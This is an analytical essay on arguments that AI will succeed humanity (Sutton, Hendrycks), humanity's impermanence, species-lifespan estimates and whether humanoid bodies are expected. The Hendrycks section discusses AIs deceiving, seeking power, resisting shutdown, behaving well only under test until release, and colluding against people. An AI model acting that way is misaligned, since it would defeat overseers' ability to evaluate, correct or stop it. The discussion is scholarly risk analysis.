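1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
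3. They won't stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that there will be succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". He allows that this could go well or badly.

The second step assumes more understanding than the argument needs. Engineers already build language models without understanding much of how they work, and they could reach superintelligence the same way. But understanding also matters to Sutton because he thinks we should be proud of a great transition from replicated things, which can be copied without anyone understanding them, to designed things, which their makers understand and can therefore change. If nobody understands the machines that succeed us, he could still be right that they will take over, but he would have less reason to be proud.

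There is good evidence for the third step. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, points out that no law of physics makes the human form the peak of intelligence, even while arguing against replacement. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. People still have a large part in the work, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research.

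Sutton's argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which moves from intelligence to power and skips agency. Deep Blue, for example, gained no power by winning at chess. Sutton needs to add that somebody will give very intelligent systems goals and the freedom to pursue them. That is plausible, since a capable assistant is more useful if its owner doesn't have to supervise it, and resources help with almost any goal.

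### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks reaches a similar forecast without assuming a single superintelligence. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If so, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AIs vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Later ones resemble earlier ones because engineers copy and modify what already works. Some spread faster because customers prefer them. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Chrome displaced Internet Explorer and Microsoft then built its next browser on the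 same technology.

The Price equation describes how quickly a trait spreads. If copies are exact, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z records whether an agent has the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's share of the population. Hendrycks imagines that most companies instruct their AIs not to break the law, while a few instruct theirs not to get caught. Suppose that 10 agents in 100 are of the unscrupulous kind and that they leave 1.2 copies each, against 1 for the rest. After one round their share rises from 10% to 11.8%, and after thirteen rounds they are the majority. None of their users need have wanted this.

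Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a sheep will eat it, is selfish in this sense, and so, often, is an AI that takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This wide definition makes it much easier to show that successful AIs will be selfish, but the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because a tractor that replaces farmhands would nearly qualify.

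Hendrycks gives separate reasons to expect the frightening part of the forecast, that AIs will deceive and seek power. An AI deeply embedded in its owner's business is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. AIs would also have large advantages over people. A machine that thought a million times faster than we do would have the equivalent of 11 days in each second. It could copy itself at once, whereas a new person takes nine months and then about twenty years of upbringing.

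### Objections and replies

Sutton's first step is true but too weak for his argument. People could stop succession by agreeing to limit one technology, even if they disagreed on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, and he calls for governments to cooperate.

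The best reply is that AI offers a much greater reward for cheating. No country could have won a war by making more refrigerants. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to be defeated without them. They might well take that risk. A limit on AI would also have to last as long as anyone could break it. Succession therefore isn't inevitable, contrary to Sutton's claim, but preventing it permanently would be very hard.

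A different objection to Hendrycks's first premise is that designers select too. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and AI companies test their models and can refuse to release dangerous ones. In the example above, if a regulator's fines cut the unscrupulous agents to 0.8 copies each, those agents would become rarer with every round. Shapiro adds that nobody will fund a replacement for humanity, because investors want to survive like everyone else.

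But people could hand over control without paying for a replacement. Shapiro himself imagines us delegating a little more each year, though he isn't convinced that this will happen. Hendrycks answers that designers can remove only the faults they detect. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during US government tests. An AI that recognised a test could likewise behave well until its release, and designers would then be selecting for skill at passing tests. Customers also choose between designers, so a careful company can lose its market to a careless one. How much designers can do therefore depends on how good their tests are and whether their competitors have to meet the same standard.

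The step from intelligence to power looks weakest when we consider how people get power now. Professors don't govern most countries, and people with power depend on others. A general needs soldiers who will obey, and an owner needs courts that will recognise the title. Sutton remarks that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and many of them must be cleverer than the people who do. Allies can also make up for individual weakness. Hendrycks draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that humans band together to resist anyone who tries to dominate them.

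Defenders of Sutton can answer that people differ only slightly from one another in intelligence. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival depends on our decisions, and no alliance among gorillas would change that. A superintelligence could also work through our institutions rather than defeat them. If ministers and directors followed its advice because it kept proving right, the institutions would gradually come to carry out its decisions. This reply is convincing if machines become far more intelligent than people. It is much less convincing while they are only somewhat more capable, and institutions might use that period to set terms.

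Even very capable AIs might hold one another in check. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would act together against any member that tried to dominate the rest. He calls it perhaps the best defence against selfish AIs but admits that it would be useless if one agent became stronger than all the others combined. The AIs might also collude against us unless they still needed us, and we may have little to offer them. Hendrycks suggests making AIs artificially dependent on human wellbeing, but he expects selection to eventually produce AIs that escape this dependence.

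A balance of power among the strong doesn't always protect the weak. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another but divided Poland among themselves. A balance of power among AIs could likewise prevent any one of them from winning and still leave humans with no control.

### What form the winner would have

Neither argument makes succession certain. Even if both succeed, we learn very little from them about what the successor would be like. Sutton explicitly includes augmented humans among the possible successors. He also leaves open how many minds there would be, asking whether an AI with extra computing power would do better to enlarge itself or to send out copies and later absorb what they learned.

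The traits Hendrycks expects successful AIs to share are all behaviours: being useful or seeming so, resisting being switched off, and gaining influence. A swarm of programs or a machine-run company could do all this. Unaided human bodies lack the advantages of speed and easy copying, but an uploaded person might have both. Hendrycks also suggests that some AIs may take on human traits to win our sympathy, in which case selection would favour some likeness to us.

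He does expect the most influential AIs to care little about people, and he fears that competition could eventually wear away every value except success in spreading. This forecast about values doesn't settle what body the winner would have, how its mind would work or whether it would descend from us. The winner would have to be better than its rivals at gaining and keeping resources, but it wouldn't need any particular form.

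## Why humanity in its present form will not last forever

Sutton and Hendrycks expect humans to lose control because of what machines will be able to do. Faggella's case against an "eternal hominid kingdom" instead rests only on the impermanence of every form of life. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 podcast *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, he said he couldn't hate those who hope for a billion-year kingdom, and joked that sea snails must once have felt the same way about their own kind. But he didn't expect the people who hope for this to win, "whether they want to or not".

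His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Every species eventually dies out or changes into something else.
2. Humans are a species.
3. Technology makes change faster.
4. So humanity's present form is temporary.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps alone. The third affects only how soon the end comes, and technology can also delay it. Faggella points out that people could now shoot down a small asteroid.

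The idea that species can go extinct was once controversial. Noema magazine quotes a French naturalist of the 1720s who thought that all species that seemed to have disappeared "certainly survive" as seeds and could return. Naturalists later changed their minds because of fossils of large animals that nobody could find alive. More than 99% of all species that have ever existed are now extinct, according to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. This is strong evidence that humans will go extinct too, but it isn't a law of nature. Unlike those species, humans know about extinction and can plan to avoid it.

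### Extinction and transformation

"Dies out or changes" covers both extinction, which leaves no descendants, and transformation, in which our descendants live on without the present human form. The American Scholar describes transhumanists as expecting *Homo sapiens* to disappear "by climbing instead of falling", and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that flourishing fully would probably mean being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Ord, who also co-authored the study of extinction rates above, hopes for this transformation while working to prevent extinction.

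Evidence about whether humanity will die out is often little help in predicting whether it will change into something else, and vice versa. The frequency of asteroid impacts, for example, has no bearing on whether people will edit their genes. Fossils don't cleanly distinguish the two outcomes, since a species that disappears from the rocks may have died out or may have evolved into another species, which is called pseudoextinction.

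### How risk adds up over time

The chance that humanity survives to some future time *t* depends on the yearly risk of extinction, added up over all the years until then. If H(t) is that total, the chance of survival is

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where exp(−H) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. The formula comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each year.

Suppose the risk is one in a million every year. After a million years, the cumulative hazard H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. After ten million years, H is 10 and the chance is about 0.005%. With any constant risk, however small, H grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero.

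But the risk might not be constant. Suppose it starts at one in a thousand a year, which is far more dangerous, and then falls:

h(t) = 0.001 / (1 + t/1000)²

Adding this up gives H(t) = t/(t + 1000), which approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The chance of survival is 61% after a thousand years and 40% after ten thousand, and it levels off at 37%, which is the chance of surviving indefinitely. So even if humanity faces some risk of extinction every year, it need not eventually die out.

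However, the risk has to fall fast enough. Without the square in the formula, the risk would still fall for ever, but H would grow without limit and the chance of survival would be 1/(1 + t/1000), which is 50% after a thousand years and 0.1% after a million.

Better defences and settlements on other planets might reduce the risk in this way, unless some of it can't be reduced. Physicists can't rule out vacuum collapse, for instance, in which empty space would drop to a lower-energy state and destroy everything the change reached. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list its rate as less than once in a billion years. If the true rate is above zero and nobody can escape it, even this tiny risk will eventually reduce the chance of survival towards zero.

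The formula also applies to humanity's present form, which survives only if humanity avoids both extinction and transformation. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is one in a million and the yearly chance of transformation is one in ten thousand. After ten thousand years, humanity has a 99% chance of having avoided extinction, but its present form has only about a 36% chance of having survived. These numbers are invented, and transformation would probably happen gradually rather than in a single year, but the example shows that the human form could be short-lived even if humanity is very unlikely to go extinct.

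### How long species last

Mammal species of the past 66 million years have lasted 1.6 to 2.3 million years on average, according to figures cited in *Parting ways*, a 2026 paper on the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages. Other estimates differ widely. One rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite from the fossil record, 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, implies an average of about 560,000 years. In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (2015), De Vos, Joppa and colleagues argued that the natural rate is well below the customary figure of one per million. Their estimate for mammals, based on family trees reconstructed from DNA, implies that a species lasts more than 40 million years, but critics dispute the method.

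The fossil record for our own relatives is thinner, and the first and last known fossils of a species almost never come from its first and last members. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, estimated how much of each species' history is missing. One of their models puts the origin of a species 370,000 years earlier on average than the published dates and its end 150,000 years later. The table gives durations in millions of years, calculated from their dates.

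| Species | From published fossil dates | After allowing for missing fossils |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| *Homo habilis* | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| *Homo sapiens*, so far | 0.20 | 0.33 |

By these figures, *Homo sapiens* is a young species. If it lasts as long as a typical species, it has several hundred thousand years left, perhaps more than a million.

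Humans may not be a typical species. No other hominin lived on every continent or numbered in the billions. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, despite our ability to learn about the threat and respond. On the other hand, our more capable ancestors probably drove some of the other hominins to extinction. Humans have had no such rival since, but anyone who expects AI to become one has little reason to be reassured by how long the average mammal species lasts.

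### A ceiling on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high the natural risk of human extinction could be, given that humans are still here. If the risk were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about one in a million, so they practically rule out any higher risk. If it were one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely. Applying the same reasoning to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives a ceiling of one in 870,000 a year. The true risk could be far below any of these ceilings.

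Humanity's long past counts against a high risk of extinction, even though only survivors can look back. If early humans needed a very long time to develop science, anyone who studies the record will find a long past, however dangerous it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bias could hide a high risk by treating the time needed to develop science as random. When the danger is high, most species that survive to develop science do so early, so they look back on a shorter past than ours. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the upper limit on the risk. The bias could hide a high risk only if science was almost certain to take about 200,000 years. They find this hard to believe, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

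Natural dangers will probably not end humanity for a very long time, but the ceilings apply only to dangers that our ancestors also faced, so we can infer almost nothing from them about the dangers people have created. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times the highest ceiling.

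The ceilings also don't apply to transformation. The two-million-year record of *Homo* begins with small-brained toolmakers and ends with us. It is good evidence both that our lineage is hard to kill and that its form changes.

### Gott's estimate and the bet on dogs

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimated how long humanity will last by assuming only that we are not living at a special time in human history. Without any data about asteroids or other species, he concluded with 95% confidence that our species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

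If an observer comes across something at a random point in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the point falls in the middle 95%. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the thing's history is over and 39/40 is to come, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the end, its future is 1/39 as long as its past. With a past of 200,000 years, humanity therefore has a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. More generally, the chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). This has the same form as the unsquared example above, in which the risk falls for ever but too slowly to give any chance of permanent survival.

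Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reported tests of the rule. He had recorded the ages of the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his earlier paper appeared. Forty had since closed, all within the predicted limits. He had done the same for the world's leaders, and the rule was right in 295 of the 312 cases with a known outcome.

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that such tests miss the point. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. By Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of living to twice its current age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died by 2008 and that he would have won every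 bet.

Gott replied that the rule works for a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves agrees with the first part and bases his objection on it. In a random group of dogs, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't help predict how long a particular dog will live once its age is known. That prediction depends on our prior beliefs about how long dogs live, after ruling out the lifespans the dog has already exceeded. The assumption that we are not at a special time plays no part in this prediction. Caves shows that Gott's rule gives correct predictions only if the prior probability of a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T². That is a reasonable starting point for something with no known natural timescale, but dogs and people have one. By Gott's rule, a one-month-old baby would have a 2.5% chance of dying within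 a day.

Gott accepts that data on lifespans give better predictions where they exist, but argues that we have none for other intelligent species. We do have some for mammals, and Gott calculates that a mammal species picked at random has between 50,000 and 7.4 million years left, with 95% confidence. He finds the similarity to his own estimate sobering. If Caves is right, the mammal figures are the real evidence and Gott's rule adds little. The rule's answer also depends on which age we start from. Applied to the genus *Homo*, it gives between about 51,000 and 78 million more years.

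Even someone who accepts Gott's estimate can't conclude that the end is near, because its lower limit of 5,100 years is about as long as people have been writing.

### The ageing Sun

The Sun is growing brighter by roughly 10% every billion years, and in about a billion years the Earth will probably be too hot to keep its oceans. Faggella mentions the Sun's eventual expansion among the dangers to life, but that is about five billion years away, and the heat will have made the planet uninhabitable long before then.

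A billion years is about 500 times as long as an average mammal species lasts, so this deadline matters only if humanity survives far longer than most species do. Even then, our descendants could escape it by leaving Earth. Gott wanted a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, because he feared that human spaceflight would end before people had settled anywhere else.

Leaving Earth would make extinction less likely but transformation more likely. People on Mars would live in about 38% of Earth's gravity and might rarely have children with anyone from Earth. Over hundreds of thousands of years, the two populations would probably diverge genetically, as isolated populations of other animals do, even without gene editing. Moving elsewhere in the universe would not let humanity last forever, since the last stars will probably burn out in about 100 trillion years.

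### Could people keep humanity as it is?

No earlier species could decide to stay the same. A future society might try, perhaps by preventing its genome from changing. Every baby is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had, so the society would have to keep a record of human genomes and check every embryo against it. It would also have to counteract selection, because any inherited trait that leads people to have more children will spread without anyone intending it. A single standard genome wouldn't work, because the differences between people are part of what humanity is now and make it less likely that one disease will kill everyone. Diseases would also keep evolving, and the society might eventually have to choose between updating its immune genes and losing many of its members.

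None of this makes the project impossible. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body plan for over 400 million years without any planning, though the species alive today are not the original ones. A determined society could probably slow biological change enormously. It would have less success with minds, because they can change a great deal while genes barely change. People of ten thousand years ago had nearly the same genes as we do, but none of them could read.

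A society could instead forbid anyone to build a successor. By the same survival formula, a ban with a one in ten thousand chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. If it failed and the successor turned out to be more powerful than its makers, they might not be able to reimpose the ban. A missed mutation is easier to fix, because a laboratory can correct it in the next generation.

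A society that refuses to change may also fall behind those that change. The economist Robin Hanson warns that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive one, as Faggella reports in *Robin Hanson*, an episode of his podcast. Faggella's example is Japan, whose rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries until American warships arrived in 1853. If the whole world agreed to stay as it was, though, such a threat could come only from someone who broke the agreement or from aliens. Faggella takes the second possibility seriously and speaks of someone in the galaxy "playing with the black pieces".

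Faggella's host on the Future of Life Institute podcast made the opposite point about adaptation. He would bet that most civilisations that spread through space were biased in favour of themselves, since one that didn't care about its own survival would be less likely to survive. If so, wanting to preserve humanity might help it last. Faggella agreed that a society needs some attachment to itself, along with some willingness to change.

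A machine might be the most reliable way to enforce a ban on building successors to humanity. Software can check its copies for errors, so it might apply the same rules for millions of years, and its risk of failure might fall fast enough that the ban could conceivably last forever. But a machine that could stop every human and every other machine from building a successor would be the most powerful agent in the world. Humans might keep their form under its protection, but they would no longer rule.

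### What follows from "not forever"

The fact that humanity's present form will end doesn't show that anyone may end it now, or that the loss would be small if they did, just as a doctor may not kill a patient because the patient will die someday. If the risk of ending were a constant one in a million a year, humanity would last another million years on average, or about 40,000 generations.

Faggella accepts this. When his host asked whether his view meant that people should race to build superintelligence, he answered, "Not at all." He said that for practical purposes he is more or less on humanity's side at present and doesn't want to destroy what people value today for the sake of something hypothetical. In the same interview, he called humanity's "attenuation", its gradual decline, "imminent". Impermanence doesn't support that claim, because humanity could still have most of its history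 ahead of it even if it must end some day. To show that the end is close, he needs a forecast about AI like Sutton's or Hendrycks's.

Killing a patient takes away a future the patient would have had, but human form could disappear without anyone losing their life if people changed themselves voluntarily over many generations. So the comparison with killing shows that "it will end anyway" is a bad excuse for ending human form, but it doesn't show that every way of ending it is wrong.

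A will may be a better comparison for what Faggella wants. A farmer who knows she will die would be reckless not to decide who gets the farm, but her will doesn't entitle her heirs to hasten her death. Faggella's search for a worthy successor makes sense as planning of this kind. He worries that if humans stay weak, an asteroid, the Sun or a hostile species could end all life that began on Earth, and he thinks a stronger intelligence could keep the "torch" of life burning. This is a reason to want capable descendants eventually, though the threat from the Sun is several hundred million years away.

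Like humanity, a posthuman civilisation would need its yearly risk to fall quickly, and it would run out of stars. If human rule weren't worth keeping because it can't last for ever, posthuman rule wouldn't be worth establishing either. Faggella has a separate objection to human permanence, in a tweet quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". That is a judgement about whether an eternal human kingdom would be good. It needs its own defence, because proving such a kingdom impossible doesn't show that it would be bad.

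Some people worry that impermanence would make our lives meaningless. On *Future Generations*, a Minds Almost Meeting podcast with Hanson, the other speaker worries that humanity is "a pyramid scheme". If our lives get their meaning from the generations that follow, the last generation's lives will have none, and neither will the lives of the generation that worked for them, and so on back to us. A posthuman lineage would have the same problem, because it would also have a last generation. It is better to conclude that lives don't get all their meaning from what comes later. A nurse who eases someone's pain has done something worthwhile, even if no one is alive to benefit from it in a million years.

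The argument refutes any plan that works only if present human form is permanent. One example is an AI safety scheme that requires unmodified humans to supervise the machines forever, with no provision for those supervisors changing or disappearing. It also refutes any estimate of the future's value that assumes trillions of years of people just like us. A plan to keep humans in charge for the next thousand years, while they work out what they would be willing to become, doesn't depend on permanence.

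## Would a human-like body be expected?

If the human shape is unusually good for an intelligent agent, something like it could return even if humanity's present form disappeared, or it could appear in machines. Biologists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly with aliens in mind. The argument is about convergence, in which separate lines of development independently arrive at similar solutions. Dolphins descend from land mammals and sharks never left the sea, but the two have much the same outline because water resists all fast swimmers in the same way. If making tools restricts a body as strictly as fast swimming does, intelligent species everywhere should have two arms, two legs and a head on top.

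### The dispute over humanoid aliens

In *Huminoids on Other Planets?* (1964), the biologist Robert Bieri concluded that intelligent aliens would probably look very much like us. He reasoned from physics and chemistry, which are the same on every planet. An animal that moves forward does best with its eyes at the front and its brain close behind them, so that signals have a short way to travel. It needs limbs to handle things, but every extra pair takes food to grow and effort to control. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about alien life, lists twelve other writers who share Bieri's view, as well as a group who disagree.

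The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris later collected much more evidence for this view. Camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, octopuses and some jellyfish. Legs and large brains also evolved more than once. In *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, Conway Morris (2003) adds that ants farm and wage war, as people do. He infers that only a few solutions work, so the same ones keep evolving, and something like a human would probably evolve again.

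In 1982 the Canadian palaeontologist Dale Russell imagined how this might have happened on Earth. He started with *Stenonychosaurus*, a small dinosaur with a large brain for its size, forward-facing eyes and grasping hands, and asked what its descendants might have become if the dinosaurs had not died out. A much larger brain would be heavy, he reasoned, and a heavy head balances most easily on top of an upright body. An upright animal does not need a long tail as a counterweight. The life-sized "dinosauroid" that he and the model-maker Ron Séguin built looked like a bald, scaly person with three fingers on each hand.

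The evolutionary biologist George Gaylord Simpson had taken the opposite side in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" (1964). According to Conway Morris, he accepted that the universe is big enough to contain many planets with life but denied that Earth's history could show what had happened on them. Every species is the product of a long series of mutations, deaths and changes of climate, each dependent on earlier ones. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist," he wrote, in a passage quoted on David Darling's website.

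That sentence is surely true, but it is about one species. Dolphins and sharks have similar bodies even though very different events produced them. To rule out humanoids, Simpson needed to show that different histories would lead to different shapes as well as different species.

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could rewind the tape of life and play it again, nothing like a human would appear. He drew on fossils of sea creatures about 500 million years old, some with bodies unlike anything alive today. One had five eyes and a long hose on its head that ended in a claw (*Improbable Destinies*, London Review of Books). Gould thought luck had largely decided which of these creatures left descendants, so different ones would survive in a replay. Later researchers found that several of the oddest fossils were relatives of familiar groups such as insects and velvet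 worms, so fewer body plans disappeared than Gould believed, though this doesn't tell us whether the survivors were better or just luckier.

Gould's claim is also narrower than people often assume. According to *SETI in vivo* (2017), he accepted that evolution could reach intelligence by other routes but wasn't sure what form it would take. The science writer Michael Shermer, in *Will E.T. Look Like Us?*, similarly thinks that intelligent aliens may be very likely and humanoid ones very unlikely. Even if each route to intelligence is improbable, many routes together could give a good chance of it, but most of them would not lead to a human shape.

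### When convergence shows a general law

Both sides appeal to eyes, limbs and brains, so they need a way to tell which repeated outcomes are evidence of a general law. The philosopher Russell Powell (2020) offers one in *Contingency and Convergence*. A repeated outcome is good evidence if separate lineages reached it from different starting points. If they inherited the specific machinery for producing it from a common ancestor, the repetition may show only what that ancestor's descendants could easily evolve, and the descendants of a different ancestor might have repeatedly evolved something else.

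Sticklebacks are a clear case of shared ancestry. Many populations of these small fish moved from the sea into separate lakes and lost most of their armour plates. In most lakes they did so through the same variant of one gene, which was already present in the sea population. We therefore can't infer that armoured fish on another planet would lose their armour in lakes.

Camera eyes are harder to judge. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses had light-sensitive cells at most, but both use versions of the same gene, *Pax6*, to start building eyes. On Powell's account, the answer depends on how specifically the shared gene determines the result. In 1995, biologists activated the mouse version of the gene in parts of a fruit fly where eyes don't normally grow. The fly grew extra eyes on its legs and wings, and these were compound eyes like a fly's normal ones. The gene therefore does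 more to trigger eye growth than to specify the kind of eye, and the similarity between our eyes and an octopus's has more to do with the laws of optics than with the shared gene.

Insects and vertebrates evolved jointed legs separately, so legs are probably a good way to move about on land anywhere. The number of legs, however, varies with ancestry. Land vertebrates have four limbs, or had ancestors with four, because they descend from fish with two pairs of fins. Insects have six legs and spiders have eight. Our ancestors could free their hands only by standing on their other two limbs, but a vertebrate with six limbs could have had two hands and still walked on four legs, like a centaur.

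The dinosauroid does badly on this test. Russell's dinosaur and humans both inherited four limbs from a common fish ancestor, and the dinosaur already walked on two legs and had hands. Much of the resemblance was there from the start, and Russell added the upright posture himself. Crows are descended from dinosaurs and have brains about as large for their bodies as those of some apes, but they still carry their bodies roughly horizontally.

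Crows also show that animals can converge on problem-solving without converging on a body. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs and use them to pull grubs from holes. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and they handle tools with their beaks, while chimpanzees use their fingers. Octopuses, which are even more distantly related to us, open jars and carry coconut shells to hide in, but they have eight arms and no bones, and most of their nerve cells are in their arms. Ants, Conway Morris's example of convergence on farming, also have bodies very different from ours. He himself points out how alien their societies look, with their jointed outer skeletons and compound eyes.

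A defender of humanoids can fairly reply that the bodies of crows and octopuses may be why neither has built a radio telescope. Nobody can light a fire underwater, and a flying bird can't carry much weight. But this argument favours certain abilities over any one shape. A technological species probably needs to live on land, at least part of the time, and to handle objects finely. An elephant's trunk can pick up a single peanut, so an animal with two trunks and six legs might be very good at making things.

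### Why one technological species is weak evidence

Any species that asked whether to expect its own body shape in other technological species would have itself as an example. Astronomers with eight arms could truthfully say that every technological species they knew of had eight arms. So the fact that humans are the only species known to have built a radio telescope doesn't show that other species that built one would have a human shape.

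Suppose that on one theory all technological species have the same basic shape, and on another they come in a hundred equally common shapes. Neither theory specifies which shape the first species we observe will have, so seeing its shape gives us no reason to prefer one theory over the other. But if we then found an unrelated technological species with the same shape, that match would be a hundred times as likely on the first theory as on the second. We have observed only one technological species, our own, so we know almost nothing about how much such species vary.

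*Paleontological Tests* (2007), by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, extends this criticism to intelligence itself. Lineweaver attacks what he calls the "Planet of the Apes" idea, that other species would take over the intelligence niche if we left it. An elephant looking back at its own ancestors would see noses getting longer and might conclude that evolution favours trunks. Australia and South America produced nothing like human intelligence during the tens of millions of years they were cut off from other continents.

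However, something can happen only once without being improbable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) gives other explanations for the seemingly unique events in our history. Conditions may have prevented these events until late, for example because the air contained too little oxygen. The first lineage to take a step may also have prevented others from taking it, as humans may have done to the other hominins. We therefore can't tell from the fossil record whether technological species are rare, but nothing in it suggests that evolving intelligence is likely to produce a human shape.

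### The case for humanoid robots

Engineers can choose a robot's body without waiting for evolution, and many companies have chosen a human-like one. Their main reason is that buildings, vehicles and tools already fit people. A robot with our height, reach and hands could climb stairs, open doors and pick up a drill, so a factory owner could replace a worker without altering the factory. Companies could also make one general design in huge numbers, which should be cheaper than designing a separate machine for every job.

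The other reason is training data. Video of people doing things with their hands is plentiful, and a robot that sees and moves as we do can imitate it more directly. Figure, a Californian company, tested this in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The human data helped a great deal, but the robots were humanoid in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether two arms on a wheeled base could have learned just as much.

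### Brooks's objections

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that video leaves out most of what hands do. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, although her sight was unaffected.

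Brooks also disputes companies' reasoning that because enough text taught language models to write fluently, enough video will teach robots to use their hands skilfully. He replies that engineers could already record and transmit speech, pictures and text in forms that keep what people need to understand them, but that nobody has a comparable way to record touch. A robot trained on video alone therefore lacks the most important data.

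This argument may underrate how well learning systems can do without information that humans rely on. Brooks admits that language models became fluent with no direct experience of the world, which surprised nearly everyone in the field. Figure's results also show faster progress than Brooks's essay might suggest. But they don't refute his point about touch, since folding a towel is an unusually forgiving task. His colleague Benjie Holson had already observed that a robot can fold one by opening and closing its hands, with a precision of one to three centimetres. Finding a key in a bag by feel would be a better test.

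Balance is a separate problem. People walk with springy tendons that store energy from one step and release it in the next. Most walking robots are stiff, and their motors correct a stumble with a sudden burst of energy. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. Size makes this much worse, because a robot's mass grows with the cube of its height. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that it also needs eight times the energy to steady itself. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

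Cost matters too. Computer chips became exponentially cheaper as engineers made their parts smaller, but a robot that lifts heavy boxes can't shrink in the same way. In a talk that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes, Brooks guesses that humanoid hardware might eventually cost a quarter of what it does now.

Finally, other shapes often do the job better. Most industrial robots don't need fingers and grip with two flat jaws or suction cups. Brooks predicts that over the next fifteen years "humanoid" robots will get wheels for feet, one to three arms, and sometimes eyes in their hands, and that people will still call them humanoid. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in being right, but he has also been building humanoids since 1992.

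Industry forecasts for humanoid robots differ. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the remaining problems were a few years from being solved, according to Scientific American. Six months later, Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

### What humanoid robots do in 2026

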